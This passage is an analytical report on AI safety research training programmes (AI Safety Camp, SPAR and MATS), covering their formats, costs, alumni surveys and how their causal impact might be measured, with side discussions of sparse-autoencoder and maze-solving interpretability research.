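In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results from using SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes on the model's activations did very well. Probes limited to a few SAE latents did worse, especially on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

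The team deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs but kept them as a tool, and found them useful for spotting problems in datasets. The team's result fits the first-letter experiments, in which linear probes also outperformed SAEs. Where labels exist, there is often little reason to expect an SAE to outperform a probe, because a probe learns from the labelled examples and can use any direction in the activations, whereas an SAE's directions are fixed before anyone chooses the task.

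The case for SAEs is stronger when researchers don't yet know what to look for. For example, Kissane and Krzyzanowski found that the word "and" mattered in the IOI circuit by looking at the latents, without having to guess this beforehand. In August 2025, Nanda similarly advised applicants that SAEs are useful, but that it is easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do.

Other researchers still use the scholars' designs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies BatchTopK to a network that designs molecules, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it for every SAE in its experiments. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) compares SAE designs, including BatchTopK and its more elaborate Matryoshka version. With a probe limited to one latent, the Matryoshka version's best accuracy was 0.774, barely above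 BatchTopK's 0.773.

Transcoders have found a use of their own. Anthropic's 2025 papers use them to build attribution graphs, which ARENA now teaches to beginners.

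## Part-time and remote programmes

Most of the papers above came from people who could do research full-time for several months. AI Safety Camp and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) are for people with less time, who join a research project online for a few hours a week.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and has run online since its fourth edition. A research lead proposes each project, recruits a team and works on the project with them. According to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024), leads apply in September and improve their proposals with help from staff in October. Team applications open in November, the leads hold interviews in December, and the teams work from mid-January to April. Staff spend more time commenting individually on every proposal than on anything else. They ask whether a remote team could finish the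 project in three months. AI Safety Camp also tells leads that it rejects projects likely to improve AI capabilities more than safety.

A lead at AI Safety Camp is often much less experienced than a MATS mentor. One of the camp's organisers wrote that it sets a lower bar for leads so that it can have many more of them, some of whom are learning to lead as they go. In one call for leads, the camp required at least 10 hours of work a week. Each team also has a coordinator, who schedules meetings and checks on progress in addition to doing research.

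The time required from team members has fallen. AI Safety Camp (2023) asked for at least 10 hours a week over three and a half months that spring, while the call for the 2024 camp (AI Safety Camp, 2023) asked for five. In 2024, AI Safety Camp counted 130 participants in 26 projects, an average of five per project. It later gave a total of 159, which probably includes the leads. Teams can be much larger. According to AI Safety Camp, a 2023 project on working with language models had a lead and 11 members, who split their time between six smaller projects.

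Pay has been unreliable. Before the 2023 camp, a confirmed grant fell through, and the organisers could say only that members might get at least $500 a month if they received another grant. The two organisers of the 2024 camp had already frozen their salaries when they advertised it. By the end of that camp, stipend money had almost run out, and they planned to give any funds they raised to participants from poorer countries first.

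### SPAR

SPAR began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the spring of 2023. The student group BASIS (2023) founded it, taking the name and much of the design from a Stanford programme. BASIS asked nearby researchers for project ideas, and 12 offered to supervise. The programme accepted 38 of 96 applicants (40%). The acceptance rate was higher for Berkeley students than for outsiders (50% against 34%), partly because mentors saw the Berkeley applications first.

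SPAR's mentors propose the projects and choose their own participants, as MATS mentors do, but they needn't be established researchers. BASIS thought graduate students and some MATS scholars would make good mentors for undergraduates, and four of the 11 projects it lists had supervisors with a MATS affiliation. By the summer of 2024, SPAR (2024) was inviting graduate students, academics and people with full-time research experience, including former MATS scholars, to mentor.

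SPAR projects last about three months. SPAR's website describes it as a volunteer programme in which participants usually work 5 to 20 hours a week and mentors 2 to 10. According to SPAR, a project can get 5 to 100 hours of work a week in total, because mentors choose the size of their team. In the first round, Berkeley students could earn course credit, but SPAR had no money to refund computing costs immediately.

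### How much of it was interpretability

Both programmes cover much more than interpretability. AI Safety Camp also hosts projects on law, campaigning and the theory of agents. The counts in the table are approximate because they are based on project titles. The last column adds borderline cases, such as steering models with activation vectors or detecting backdoors in small networks.

| Round | Projects listed | Clearly interpretability | With borderline cases |
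|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, 2023 | 14 | 1 (7%) | 2 (14%) |
| SPAR, spring 2023 | 11 | 3 (27%) | 5 (45%) |
| AI Safety Camp, 2024 | 29 | 4 (14%) | 6 (21%) |

At MATS, the interpretability share was about a fifth in summer 2023 and higher the next winter. SPAR's share was comparable, though it had only 11 projects, so each project changes the share by nine points. The camp's share was lower, probably because it accepts whatever its leads propose, and many leads work on other topics.

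SPAR's three clear cases were about separating the features in a network's activations and about finding a model's representation of truth. Joe Benton, who had helped with the puzzle behind Chughtai's universality paper, supervised the one on separating features. Of the borderline projects, Erik Jenner's led to a public write-up in June 2023 comparing causal scrubbing with other methods for testing whether a proposed explanation of a network's computation is right.

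### A maze project from camp to paper

The one clear interpretability project at the 2023 camp was Michael Ivanitskiy's *Understanding Search in Transformers*. It led to a paper that December, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, in which Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) investigated whether a transformer that solves mazes builds an internal map. They thank the camp for its initial support and for bringing many of them together.

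Their networks receive a maze as text that lists every pair of squares joined by a passage, in random order, followed by the start and the target. The network has to output the shortest route. On new 6 × 6 mazes, the best network gave exactly the right route 82.4% of the time. Its routes reached the target in 99.2% of mazes but avoided crossing walls in only 84.0%, so at least 15% reached the target by crossing a wall. On 7 × 7 mazes, which were larger than the dense mazes in its training, it gave the exact route only 29.3% of the time.

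The team looked for a map in the activations at a single token, the marker after which the route begins. They trained four linear probes for each square, one per side, to predict whether there was a wall. Probes on the second layer did best, with accuracy above 90%.

Some of these answers are easy to guess. A 6 × 6 maze has 36 × 4 = 144 sides to classify, and the 24 on the outer boundary are always walls. If there is exactly one route between any two squares, the maze has 35 passages, each counted twice because two squares share it. Always answering "wall" at the boundary and "open" everywhere else would then be right for 24 + 70 = 94 sides, or 65%. The probes did much better, so a large part of the maze was readable from one token.

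The map also became clearer during training at about the times the network's performance improved most. But Ivanitskiy and colleagues considered this incomplete evidence that the network uses the map, and attempts to change the network's route using the directions from the probes failed.

In a second paper a year later, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), Spies, Edwards and colleagues addressed this by training new networks and using sparse autoencoders instead of probes. They found latents for individual maze passages. When they switched one on, the network could behave as if that passage existed and plan a route through it. Switching latents off worked less well. In one network, each passage involved two latents, one general and one specific, and the researchers think this is why a single direction from a probe had not worked.

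This is a good result for a project that began with people working about 10 hours a week, but the camp covered only the beginning. The first paper appeared almost six months after the camp ended, and the causal evidence took another year. By then three of the authors had been on a research visit to FAR Labs, and the camp doesn't appear in the second paper's acknowledgements.

### Arb Research's assessment

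AI Safety Camp paid the research firm Arb $10,000 to assess its impact. Holton and Yagudin disclose that both of Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, and that the organisers could comment before publication. Holton led the investigation and had expected to find that the camp had changed almost nobody's career.

Holton and Yagudin surveyed all past participants and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong views are more likely to answer such surveys, so Holton and Yagudin also researched the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI safety before the camp and had published something since, apart from work on their camp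 project. Eight of the 21 (7.9% of the 101) had no previous research experience in AI or a related field, and so had plausibly changed direction.

Holton concluded, with 70% confidence, that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. This is too confident, because with eight people out of 101, sampling error alone produces a 70% interval of about 5–11%. That leaves almost no room for mistakes about why those eight changed direction. All of them were already interested enough in AI safety to apply, so some would probably have entered the field another way.

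The cost per new researcher is the yearly budget divided by the product of the number of participants and the conversion rate. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants and budgets of $60,000 or $300,000. The table adds a conversion rate of 1.6%, which is the rate if the camp was pivotal for the four survey respondents and for none of the 225 people who didn't reply.

| Yearly budget | 1.6% converted | 5% converted | 10% converted |
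|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $37,500 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $187,500 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Their headline figure of $12,000–30,000 pairs the small budget with the low rate and the large budget with the high rate. That would make sense if more money produced more researchers per participant, but they have no evidence that it does. The $6,000–60,000 range describes their uncertainty better.

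Holton and Yagudin compare the headline figure with Long-Term Future Fund grants for people learning to do safety research, which cost about $53,000 a year. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but they did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research. Someone with one minor publication counts as much in their total as Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research and whom they consider typical of the eight.

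The evidence on SPAR is thinner. BASIS describes how the first round ran and names three public write-ups, including a paper on misinformation accepted for a student workshop at a leading conference. It says the list is incomplete, and it does not report survey results, participants' later careers or the cost per participant.

### Hours, results and costs beside a full-time fellowship

Take a team of four people who each work 10 hours a week for 12 weeks:

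4 × 10 × 12 = 480 hours.

Two people working full-time for 10 weeks, like a pair in Nanda's stream, put in

2 × 40 × 10 = 800 hours.

The larger team therefore works 60% as many hours. At the camp's 2024 minimum of five hours a week, it works 240 hours, or 30% as many. A weekly one-hour meeting would take up 48 hours across the team, which is a tenth of the total at 10 hours a week and a fifth at five.

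The difference matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose one person needs 20 hours to run an experiment and understand the result. In the time available, a full-time scholar can do 20 of these in a row and a part-time participant only six. Four people can run experiments at the same time, but that is less useful when nobody yet knows what to try next, as is the case at the start of most interpretability projects.

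The next table compares the camp with MATS on later careers and cost. The MATS survey figures come from Longterm Wiki's summary of a survey of early cohorts. These figures need some caution because the wiki gets MATS's full name wrong.

| | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Survey replies | 24 (about 10%) | 72 (46%) |
| Respondents working on AI safety | 71%, including side projects | 78% |
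| People who had published | 48 of 101 tracked, on AI or AI safety | 68% of respondents, on alignment |
| Cost per participant | about $350 to $1,900 | about $32,500 |

The career figures are close, but the camp's are based on far fewer replies and include side projects. Its publication figure also includes research unrelated to safety. MATS is more selective too, so its alumni would probably have published more even without the programme. A MATS staff member wrote in the comments on Arb's assessment that MATS mostly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway. The cost of bringing one person into the field is therefore a poor measure of what MATS does.

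The costs are easier to compare. AI Safety Camp proposed a minimal budget of $58,000 for its 2025 camp and a normal one of $313,000, including $185,000 for stipends. The camp's figures in the table use the organisers' guess that 40 leads and 125 team members would take part. The MATS figure is Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant divided by the number of scholars.

MATS costs about 17 times as much per person as the camp with stipends, but its scholars also work many more hours. If the camp's leads work 10 hours a week and its members five, they do

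(40 × 10 + 125 × 5) × 12 = 12,300 hours

over 12 weeks, at about $25 an hour. The 2022 MATS grant comes to roughly $100 for each hour of the eight-week research phase. So the camp is cheaper by a factor of about four per hour of research. Some of the extra money at MATS paid for housing, an office and contact with experienced mentors, which may well make an hour more productive.

### What the part-time form does well

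People can try research part-time without giving up their jobs, so they lose little if they find they dislike it. At the camp they can work in the evenings, while Nanda's sprint might require them to take leave. The camp's organisers say that established academics and software engineers join for this reason.

Some participants then go on to full-time programmes. One camp alumnus described leaving a job, working on a camp project for four months, attending MATS and its extension, and then living on research grants. Lucia Quirke co-authored the maze paper and is first author of the German neuron paper from the summer 2023 MATS cohort.

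The part-time programmes also train mentors. MATS takes few mentors without a research record, and having one doesn't mean that someone can supervise. At SPAR, a graduate student can find out whether they can by supervising a team of three. The same MATS staff member wrote that several MATS alumni credit AI Safety Camp and SPAR with teaching them to lead research. Good mentors are scarcer than good applicants, so training them may be more valuable to the field than the projects.

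### How it goes wrong

Unpaid participants can leave whenever a job or an exam gets in the way. If each member of a four-person team independently had a 20% chance of leaving early, the chance that all four stayed would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so most teams would lose somebody. AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* calls stipends a "commitment device" for this reason, and they also spare young researchers from taking on other paid work. The camp offered 29 projects for 2024 and ran 26, but this doesn't show how many individuals dropped out.

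Slow feedback is a bigger problem when the project lead is inexperienced. A new lead may not recognise a bad idea that an experienced mentor would catch until an experiment fails. At 10 hours a week, that can take one of the programme's three months. The camp's staff catch some bad ideas when they comment on proposals, but they have less time once the projects start. Under the minimal budget for 2025, they would have given teams no continuous support.

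SPAR had a similar problem in its first round. One organiser did most of the administration, and BASIS admits that it couldn't easily tell which projects were going off track. A programme in Oxford avoided this by having organisers help assign tasks, which takes more staff time. MATS pays research managers to notice such problems.

Projects that go well may still not produce a paper. The maze team needed months after the camp, and its members had to find the time and money themselves. The camp encourages teams to continue but asks them not to promise anything beyond its official end. A participant who needs a publication for a job application should therefore ask the lead, before joining, who will write the paper and when.

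### In 2026

Kairos, an organisation that supports people early in their AI safety careers, had taken over SPAR by its fifth round. In spring 2025, SPAR advertised 46 projects, and more than 160 people worked on them (SPAR, 2025). A year later, it offered over 130 projects, more than ten times as many as in its first round. The 2026 round was the first to include biosecurity projects, and its mentors came from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and Goodfire, among others. SPAR said it usually looked for mentors for that round with the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS scholar.

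AI Safety Camp still struggles to raise money. In its funding case for the eleventh edition, it asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects with two organisers, $70,000 for 35 projects with a third organiser, or $300,000 for 40 projects with stipends. As evidence of its value, it listed about $1.4 million in later grants to projects from earlier camps. Roughly two thirds of that went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI and one called *AGI Inherent Non-Safety*, so the total is weak evidence of how the technical projects did. The organisers later recruited for the eleventh edition, whose listed projects include one on using consumer pressure to change how AI companies behave.

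## Where alumni went and how much the fellowship caused

In early and mid-2024, MATS, a full-time fellowship, surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, from the pilot to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment, and 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. It is much harder to tell how many would have done the same without MATS.

### The 2024 survey

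The 78% consists of 49% who worked or interned on alignment or control and 29% who did independent research. Independent research can mean a well-funded project or a few months on a small grant, so the 49% is a better estimate of how many had found a position, though it includes interns. Among respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

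Fewer than half of the alumni answered. A response rate of 46% implies about 72 / 0.46 ≈ 157 alumni, of whom about 85 didn't reply. Among the respondents, 56 were working on alignment (78% of 72). If none of the others were, the share for all alumni would be

56 / 157 ≈ 36%,

and if all of them were, it would be

(56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%.

Neither extreme is likely. If half of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share would be about 63%. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true figure is probably below 78%.

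The publication figures need similar care. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong (45%), an online forum that doesn't require peer review. MATS reports that 78% of respondents thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without the programme. Only 68% had published anything, so this must mean 78% of those who had, or about 38 people. MATS doesn't report the two answers separately, and someone who was 90% sure they would have written the paper anyway could honestly choose "possibly".

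Fewer alumni reported a definite change in timing or quality. Ten percent said MATS brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it made their work much better. These figures may understate the effect, since someone whose paper wouldn't otherwise exist can't say how much sooner it appeared.

Of the alumni who responded, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, and 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. A programme might therefore achieve some of what MATS does by putting good newcomers in an office together, with less time from senior researchers, although the mentors are presumably one reason good newcomers apply.

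A few alumni thought MATS had set them back. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job. Another found MATS slightly negative overall and left feeling out of place in the field. A third probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, but was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. That career change would still be counted as a success in placement figures.

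### Later figures

MATS has since published several larger totals. In a 2025 call for applicants, MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* and the 2026 MATS home page give a similar share.

| Source | People | Share in the field | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey | 72 replies from about 157 | 78% | — | — |
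| 2025 call | more than 450 | 80% of those who finished before 2025 | more than 115 | more than 5,200 |
| Summer 2026 call | 446 | about 80% | more than 150 | more than 7,400 |
| Home page, 2026 | more than 527 | 80% | more than 200 | — |

The share of alumni counted as successes has hardly changed, but the definition of success has widened. The 2024 survey covered alignment and control, the later figures also include security, and the MATS home page adds transparency. MATS had also begun to accept scholars in AI governance, who now count as successes if they work on policy.

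The later figures could still be more reliable than the survey. In the comments on the 2024 results, MATS staff wrote that they were researching where every alumnus worked, since this is usually public. If the 80% comes from that research, missing survey responses wouldn't distort it much. But MATS doesn't explain the method in its calls for applicants.

Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is an outside analysis of the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, including MATS. Clay extracted the data with AI tools and used his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. The data leave out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and he calls the results directional. More than 10% of the fellows went on to another fellowship, so a fellow's next position may also be temporary.

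MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. It analysed 106 of them and warned of a strong bias towards engaged and successful alumni. The figures on employers look wrong and are not safe to use. Combining the cohorts gives about 95% at AI safety organisations and 81% at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. At least three quarters of respondents would have to be counted in both groups, and the accompanying text gives a much lower range for safety organisations.

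The same survey's question about how MATS had helped is more informative. Alumni most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). MATS concludes that skills came up less often than connections and credentials, but that is true only when the answers about connections and credentials are combined.

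Judging the fellowship's impact depends partly on whether it improved fellows' skills or only their credentials. Better skills let someone do research they couldn't have done before. A stronger CV or a reference may only help them beat another applicant to the same job, unless it helps the employer choose better.

### Interpretability researchers and new organisations

None of these surveys reports careers by research area, so the best count for interpretability comes from Nanda. In August 2025 he wrote that seven of his former scholars did interpretability research at frontier laboratories and two others led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. He had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years. Those nine are about 18% of the total, but some of the 50 had only just started, and he didn't count people at universities, nonprofits or smaller companies.

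The table gives examples of what interpretability scholars did next. The later positions come from MATS's home page, except for Conmy's, which Nanda reports.

| Scholar | Work connected with MATS | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conmy | Copy suppression | Leads the applied interpretability team at Google DeepMind |
| Joseph Bloom | Sparse autoencoders and software | Leads the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute |
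| Nina Panickssery | Steering Llama 2 | Research scientist at Anthropic |
| Robert Krzyzanowski | Sparse autoencoders for attention layers | Poseidon Research |
| Cody Rushing | Copy suppression and self-repair | AI control with Redwood Research |
| Jesse Hoogland | Developmental interpretability | Executive director of Timaeus |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Posts on mechanistic interpretability | Chief executive of Apollo Research |

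MATS chose most of these people to advertise the programme, so they aren't typical. They do show that an interpretability fellowship can lead to other kinds of work, since Rushing moved to AI control and Hobbhahn now runs an organisation.

Conmy's case shows how hard it is to assign credit. Nanda says that Conmy had already written several very good interpretability papers before joining his stream, and that Conmy thinks Nanda still added a fair amount. MATS may have helped him join Nanda's team sooner, but someone with that record would probably have found a research job without it.

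Hobbhahn makes a stronger claim for Apollo Research, which he says almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Founders need to know and trust each other and want to work on similar things. At MATS they could watch each other's research for months before committing to anything, which a reading list or a grant for independent research couldn't have offered.

Hoogland thinks something like Timaeus's developmental interpretability agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. He became interested in how AI systems develop during training while he was a MATS scholar. He also helped organise the two conferences from which the agenda emerged.

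MATS reports that about 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety company or nonprofit. Besides Apollo and Timaeus, it lists Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem, Workshop Labs and Atla AI. The cohorts up to the summer of 2024 had a little over 300 places, so the 2025 figure implies roughly 30 co-founders, several of whom may share an organisation. A founder can also have more effect than an employee who fills an existing post, because a new organisation creates posts for other people.

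### Why a placement can overstate the effect

Laura Thomas-Walters argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the post would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. She is an evaluation specialist who had no previous involvement in AI safety.

Programmes select able and motivated people, who often would have entered the field anyway. MATS looks for people who already want a career in AI safety, and in the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have found another way in, so a high placement rate may mostly reflect how well MATS selects participants.

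Mentors' assessments suggest the same. Halfway through the research phase that winter, they judged that 23 of 56 scholars could get a job offer from a laboratory's safety team within a year, and that nine could found a new research organisation. Five weeks of supervision can't account for much of that ability, so most of these scholars must have been very capable when they arrived.

Some people also have an offer before a programme starts, as many of ARENA's employed participants did. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, argues in reply to Thomas-Walters that this shouldn't be common at MATS, because a full-time job at a good safety organisation pays better and carries more prestige, so anyone with such an offer would presumably take it. This is a fair point about existing offers, but a scholar with no offer in January could still expect one by June.

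The second condition depends on how many other good candidates there are. If a laboratory would otherwise have hired an equally good researcher, the field gains nothing from the placement itself, even if the job greatly benefited the alumnus. The same can happen within a fellowship. One mentor told Rocket and colleagues that two fewer people would have had a fellowship that winter without him, but the people who missed out might not have been the two he supervised, because he believed at least one of them had an offer from another mentor.

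Only employers can say whether a post would have gone to someone else, and Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to establishing this. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports 15 cases in which its headhunters helped an employer hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Thomas-Walters also cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. The whole field had about 500 technical researchers in the winter of 2023–24, so employers probably depend much less on any one graduate now than they did then.

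Programmes can be useful without meeting both conditions. They save employers from screening hundreds of applicants, and they may help people find jobs that suit them better. But mentors give up time for their own research, which a placement rate doesn't measure.

### What scholars said they would have done

At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, Rocket and colleagues asked scholars what they would most likely have been doing if MATS didn't exist. The most common answers were:

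| Alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Up to 37% of scholars would therefore have done independent alignment research that winter anyway. The total could be lower because the results summary allows for multiple answers, although the question asked for the single best category. It could also be higher if some scholars who chose another category would have done alignment research at a job or another fellowship, such as Astra.

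In some ways, mentorship should matter most for the 24%. They had already decided to do the research, but without MATS they would have had to find out for themselves which ideas were bad. MATS may have helped them do better work or get a job sooner, but a placement survey wouldn't show this if they would have reached the same job anyway. The 13% with another mentor had less to gain, but they were only eight people. At least seven were students, and some may have had a university supervisor.

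The fellowship is more likely to have changed the careers of scholars who would otherwise have been working or taking classes. One would have worked as a software developer. Another imagined working as a research engineer at an AI laboratory, but admitted that this may not have been realistic. However, these answers cover only one winter, so they don't show what would have happened over several years. A software developer who misses one programme, for example, can apply to another six months later.

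These answers are more useful in one respect than alumni's later attributions, because scholars gave them before they knew how well the programme would go. Someone who has since built a career on a MATS project may find it hard to imagine another path. But scholars were still predicting their own behaviour, and the prediction was irrelevant by then because they had just accepted a place.

### Ten alumni under two sets of assumptions

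Suppose ten MATS alumni hold research posts and each stays for three years, which makes 30 years of work. To estimate how much of this MATS added, one needs three numbers:

- n, the number of alumni who would never have entered the field without MATS
- d, the average delay in years for the others, who would have entered later
- s, the share of posts that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to a much weaker researcher

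The gain in years of work is then

gain = s × [3n + d × (10 − n)].

The formula assumes that s is the same for both groups and leaves out posts that would otherwise have gone to someone slightly weaker. The values below are invented, with one set favourable to MATS and the other reflecting a sceptical view.

| | Favourable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Would never have entered the field (n) | 5 | 1 |
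| Delay for the others (d) | 6 months | 3 months |
| Posts otherwise empty or filled by someone much weaker (s) | 60% | 20% |
| Gain before mentors' time | 10.5 years | 1.05 years |
| Cost of mentors' time | 0.26 years | 0.78 years |
| Net gain | about 10.2 years | about 0.3 years |

In the favourable case, five people add three years each and five add half a year each. That totals 17.5 years, and 60% of it is 10.5 years. In the sceptical case, one person adds three years and nine add a quarter of a year each. That totals 5.25 years, and 20% of it is 1.05 years.

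The table's figures for mentors' time are based on the assumptions that ten placements require 13 scholars and that each scholar takes 40 hours of mentors' time, including selection. That makes 520 hours, or 0.26 of a 2,000-hour year. An hour of a mentor's time counts the same as an hour of an alumnus's in the favourable case and three times as much in the sceptical case. At five times as much, the sceptical total would be slightly negative.

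Both cases start from the same ten placements, but the favourable case gives a net gain more than 30 times as large because small disagreements about each assumption multiply. Someone who accepts the favourable values for n and d but thinks only 20% of posts would have lacked a good candidate gets 3.5 years before subtracting mentors' time, a third of the favourable figure.

The calculation leaves out the research that scholars do during the fellowship. Thirteen scholars working full-time for ten weeks put in 5,200 hours, or about 2.6 years of full-time work, minus the useful research they would have done otherwise. In the sceptical case, this contribution could matter more than the placements. The calculation also leaves out new organisations, and if Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, that effect alone could outweigh everything in the table.

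The favourable values are more believable for 2022 and 2023, when MATS had few competitors and interpretability had few trained researchers. In 2026, s is probably lower because over 2,000 fellows will finish programmes that year. n = 5 also looks optimistic. Based on the alternatives scholars stated, up to 37% would have done independent alignment research anyway, and some of the rest would surely have entered the field later.

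### Comparing applicants near the bar

Replacing assumptions about the programme's effect with evidence requires comparing scholars with similar people who didn't attend. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who scored just below the bar for a place with those who scored just above it, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme.

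*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) uses test-score cutoffs to compare barely admitted and barely rejected applicants across all 35 public universities in Texas. Those who just got in were 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, and they eventually earned 8% more. A simple comparison of graduates with everyone else would also have included differences in ability between people who get into university and people who don't.

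For a fellowship, the outcome could be whether an applicant works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, as Thomas-Walters suggests. The estimate is

effect = (outcome just above − outcome just below) / (admission rate just above − admission rate just below).

If everyone above the admissions bar gets a place and nobody below it does, the fellowship's effect on applicants near the bar is the difference in outcomes between those just above it and those just below. Suppose 60% of those just above the bar work in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 45% of those just below. The effect is then 15 percentage points, a quarter of the 60% that a programme might advertise.

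The method works only if scores can't separate people near the bar very well, and there is good reason to think this is true of fellowships. MATS's analysis describes fine ranking among its best applicants as largely guesswork. Thomas-Walters also cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later revised his ratings. The average rating barely changed, but the changes to individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of 10. He had first rated one of the two strongest performers somewhat above average and the other below average.

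#### Which bar to use

In the summer of 2026, MATS introduced central scoring, and only about the top 600 applicants could go on to apply to individual streams. Comparing applicants just above and just below that cutoff would probably not show how much the fellowship caused, because only about 120 of the 600 got an offer. Suppose one in ten of those just above the cutoff got a place and nobody below it did. Even if the fellowship raised someone's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, the two groups would differ by only 2 points, which is far too little to detect with a few hundred people.

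The lists that each stream made afterwards would allow a better comparison. The streams ranked their applicants, made offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. A researcher could compare the last person admitted to each stream with the highest-ranked person on its list who never got a place anywhere in MATS. Both would have impressed the same mentor, and the two groups would still differ almost completely in whether they got into MATS.

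With only 30 people in each group, the 15-point effect above would have a 95% margin of error of about 25 points, so the estimate could easily be zero or even negative. The study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Each cohort has at most about 100 streams, and each stream would supply one pair, so this would take at least two cohorts. Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes for this reason.

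#### What the comparison would miss

Some rejected applicants join another fellowship, and some of Nanda's trainees who did not get into his research phase found other MATS mentors. Comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff would therefore measure MATS against the next best programme. A funder choosing between programmes needs that comparison, but it would understate the effect of having fellowships at all.

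Competition for jobs causes the opposite error. If ten admitted and ten rejected applicants competed for ten posts, five from each group might be hired without the fellowship. With it, the admitted applicants have better CVs and might get eight posts, leaving two for the rejected applicants. The study would find a difference of 60 percentage points, even though the number of people working in the field had not changed.

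A commenter who had worked on selection for ML4Good, a training programme, raised a more basic objection. ML4Good chooses about 15 people but runs mainly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. A comparison of applicants near the bar does not measure the effect on those three. MATS also expects its impact to come mainly from its best participants, so a result of zero at the bar would show only that the last few places had little effect.

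Kidd also said that MATS mainly aims to speed up people's careers, so it matters less whether they would eventually have worked in safety anyway. Thomas-Walters replied that this makes the study easier, because researchers can measure the time until someone's first safety job for both groups. Kidd also objected to another commenter's suggestion of randomising admissions. He argued that mentors are volunteers who want the best applicants, and that waiting 6 to 18 months for results is a long time if advanced AI may be only a few years away. These are serious objections to randomised admissions, but a study of past applicants wouldn't change who gets in or require that wait.

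#### Whether anyone has done it

No programme seems to have published a study that uses a comparison group to estimate its effect on alumni. Thomas-Walters examined 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and Astra, and found that none had a comparison group of any kind or had followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS was one of the more open programmes. According to Kidd, the funder Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but these investigations remain private.

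MATS already has part of the data. Its *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a record of papers and citations with 584 entries for fellows from winter 2023–24 onwards. Adding rejected applicants would mean searching for the same public information about people on the waiting lists. Thomas-Walters notes that these applicants applied for a fellowship and didn't agree to take part in a study, so a programme would need their consent or a documented legal basis. ML4Good replied to her that it would try to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

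### Did MATS train people for the large laboratories?

Even a placement that MATS clearly caused is valuable only if the job is worth doing. Whether the jobs were worth doing became a dispute in 2024, after Rocket and colleagues published a survey of which employers scholars wanted to meet at a career fair. Among the 23 scholars who answered, the most common choices were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

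Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, suspected that most scholars could do more good outside the laboratories, for instance at a government AI safety institute, at METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) or by starting something new. He accepted that good safety researchers at the laboratories were important, but argued that the laboratories needed MATS's help less because they were already popular and could pay far more than governments. He asked whether preparing people to work there was the best thing a training programme could do.

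Kidd replied that the scholars' research topics explained the preference. About 44% of the cohort's work was in interpretability and 17% in oversight or control, and the laboratories had leading teams in these areas. Scholars had passed a hard selection process to work on a topic and wanted to continue with it. He added that new organisations had trouble raising money, and that a survey about a career fair couldn't show how many scholars wanted to found an organisation.

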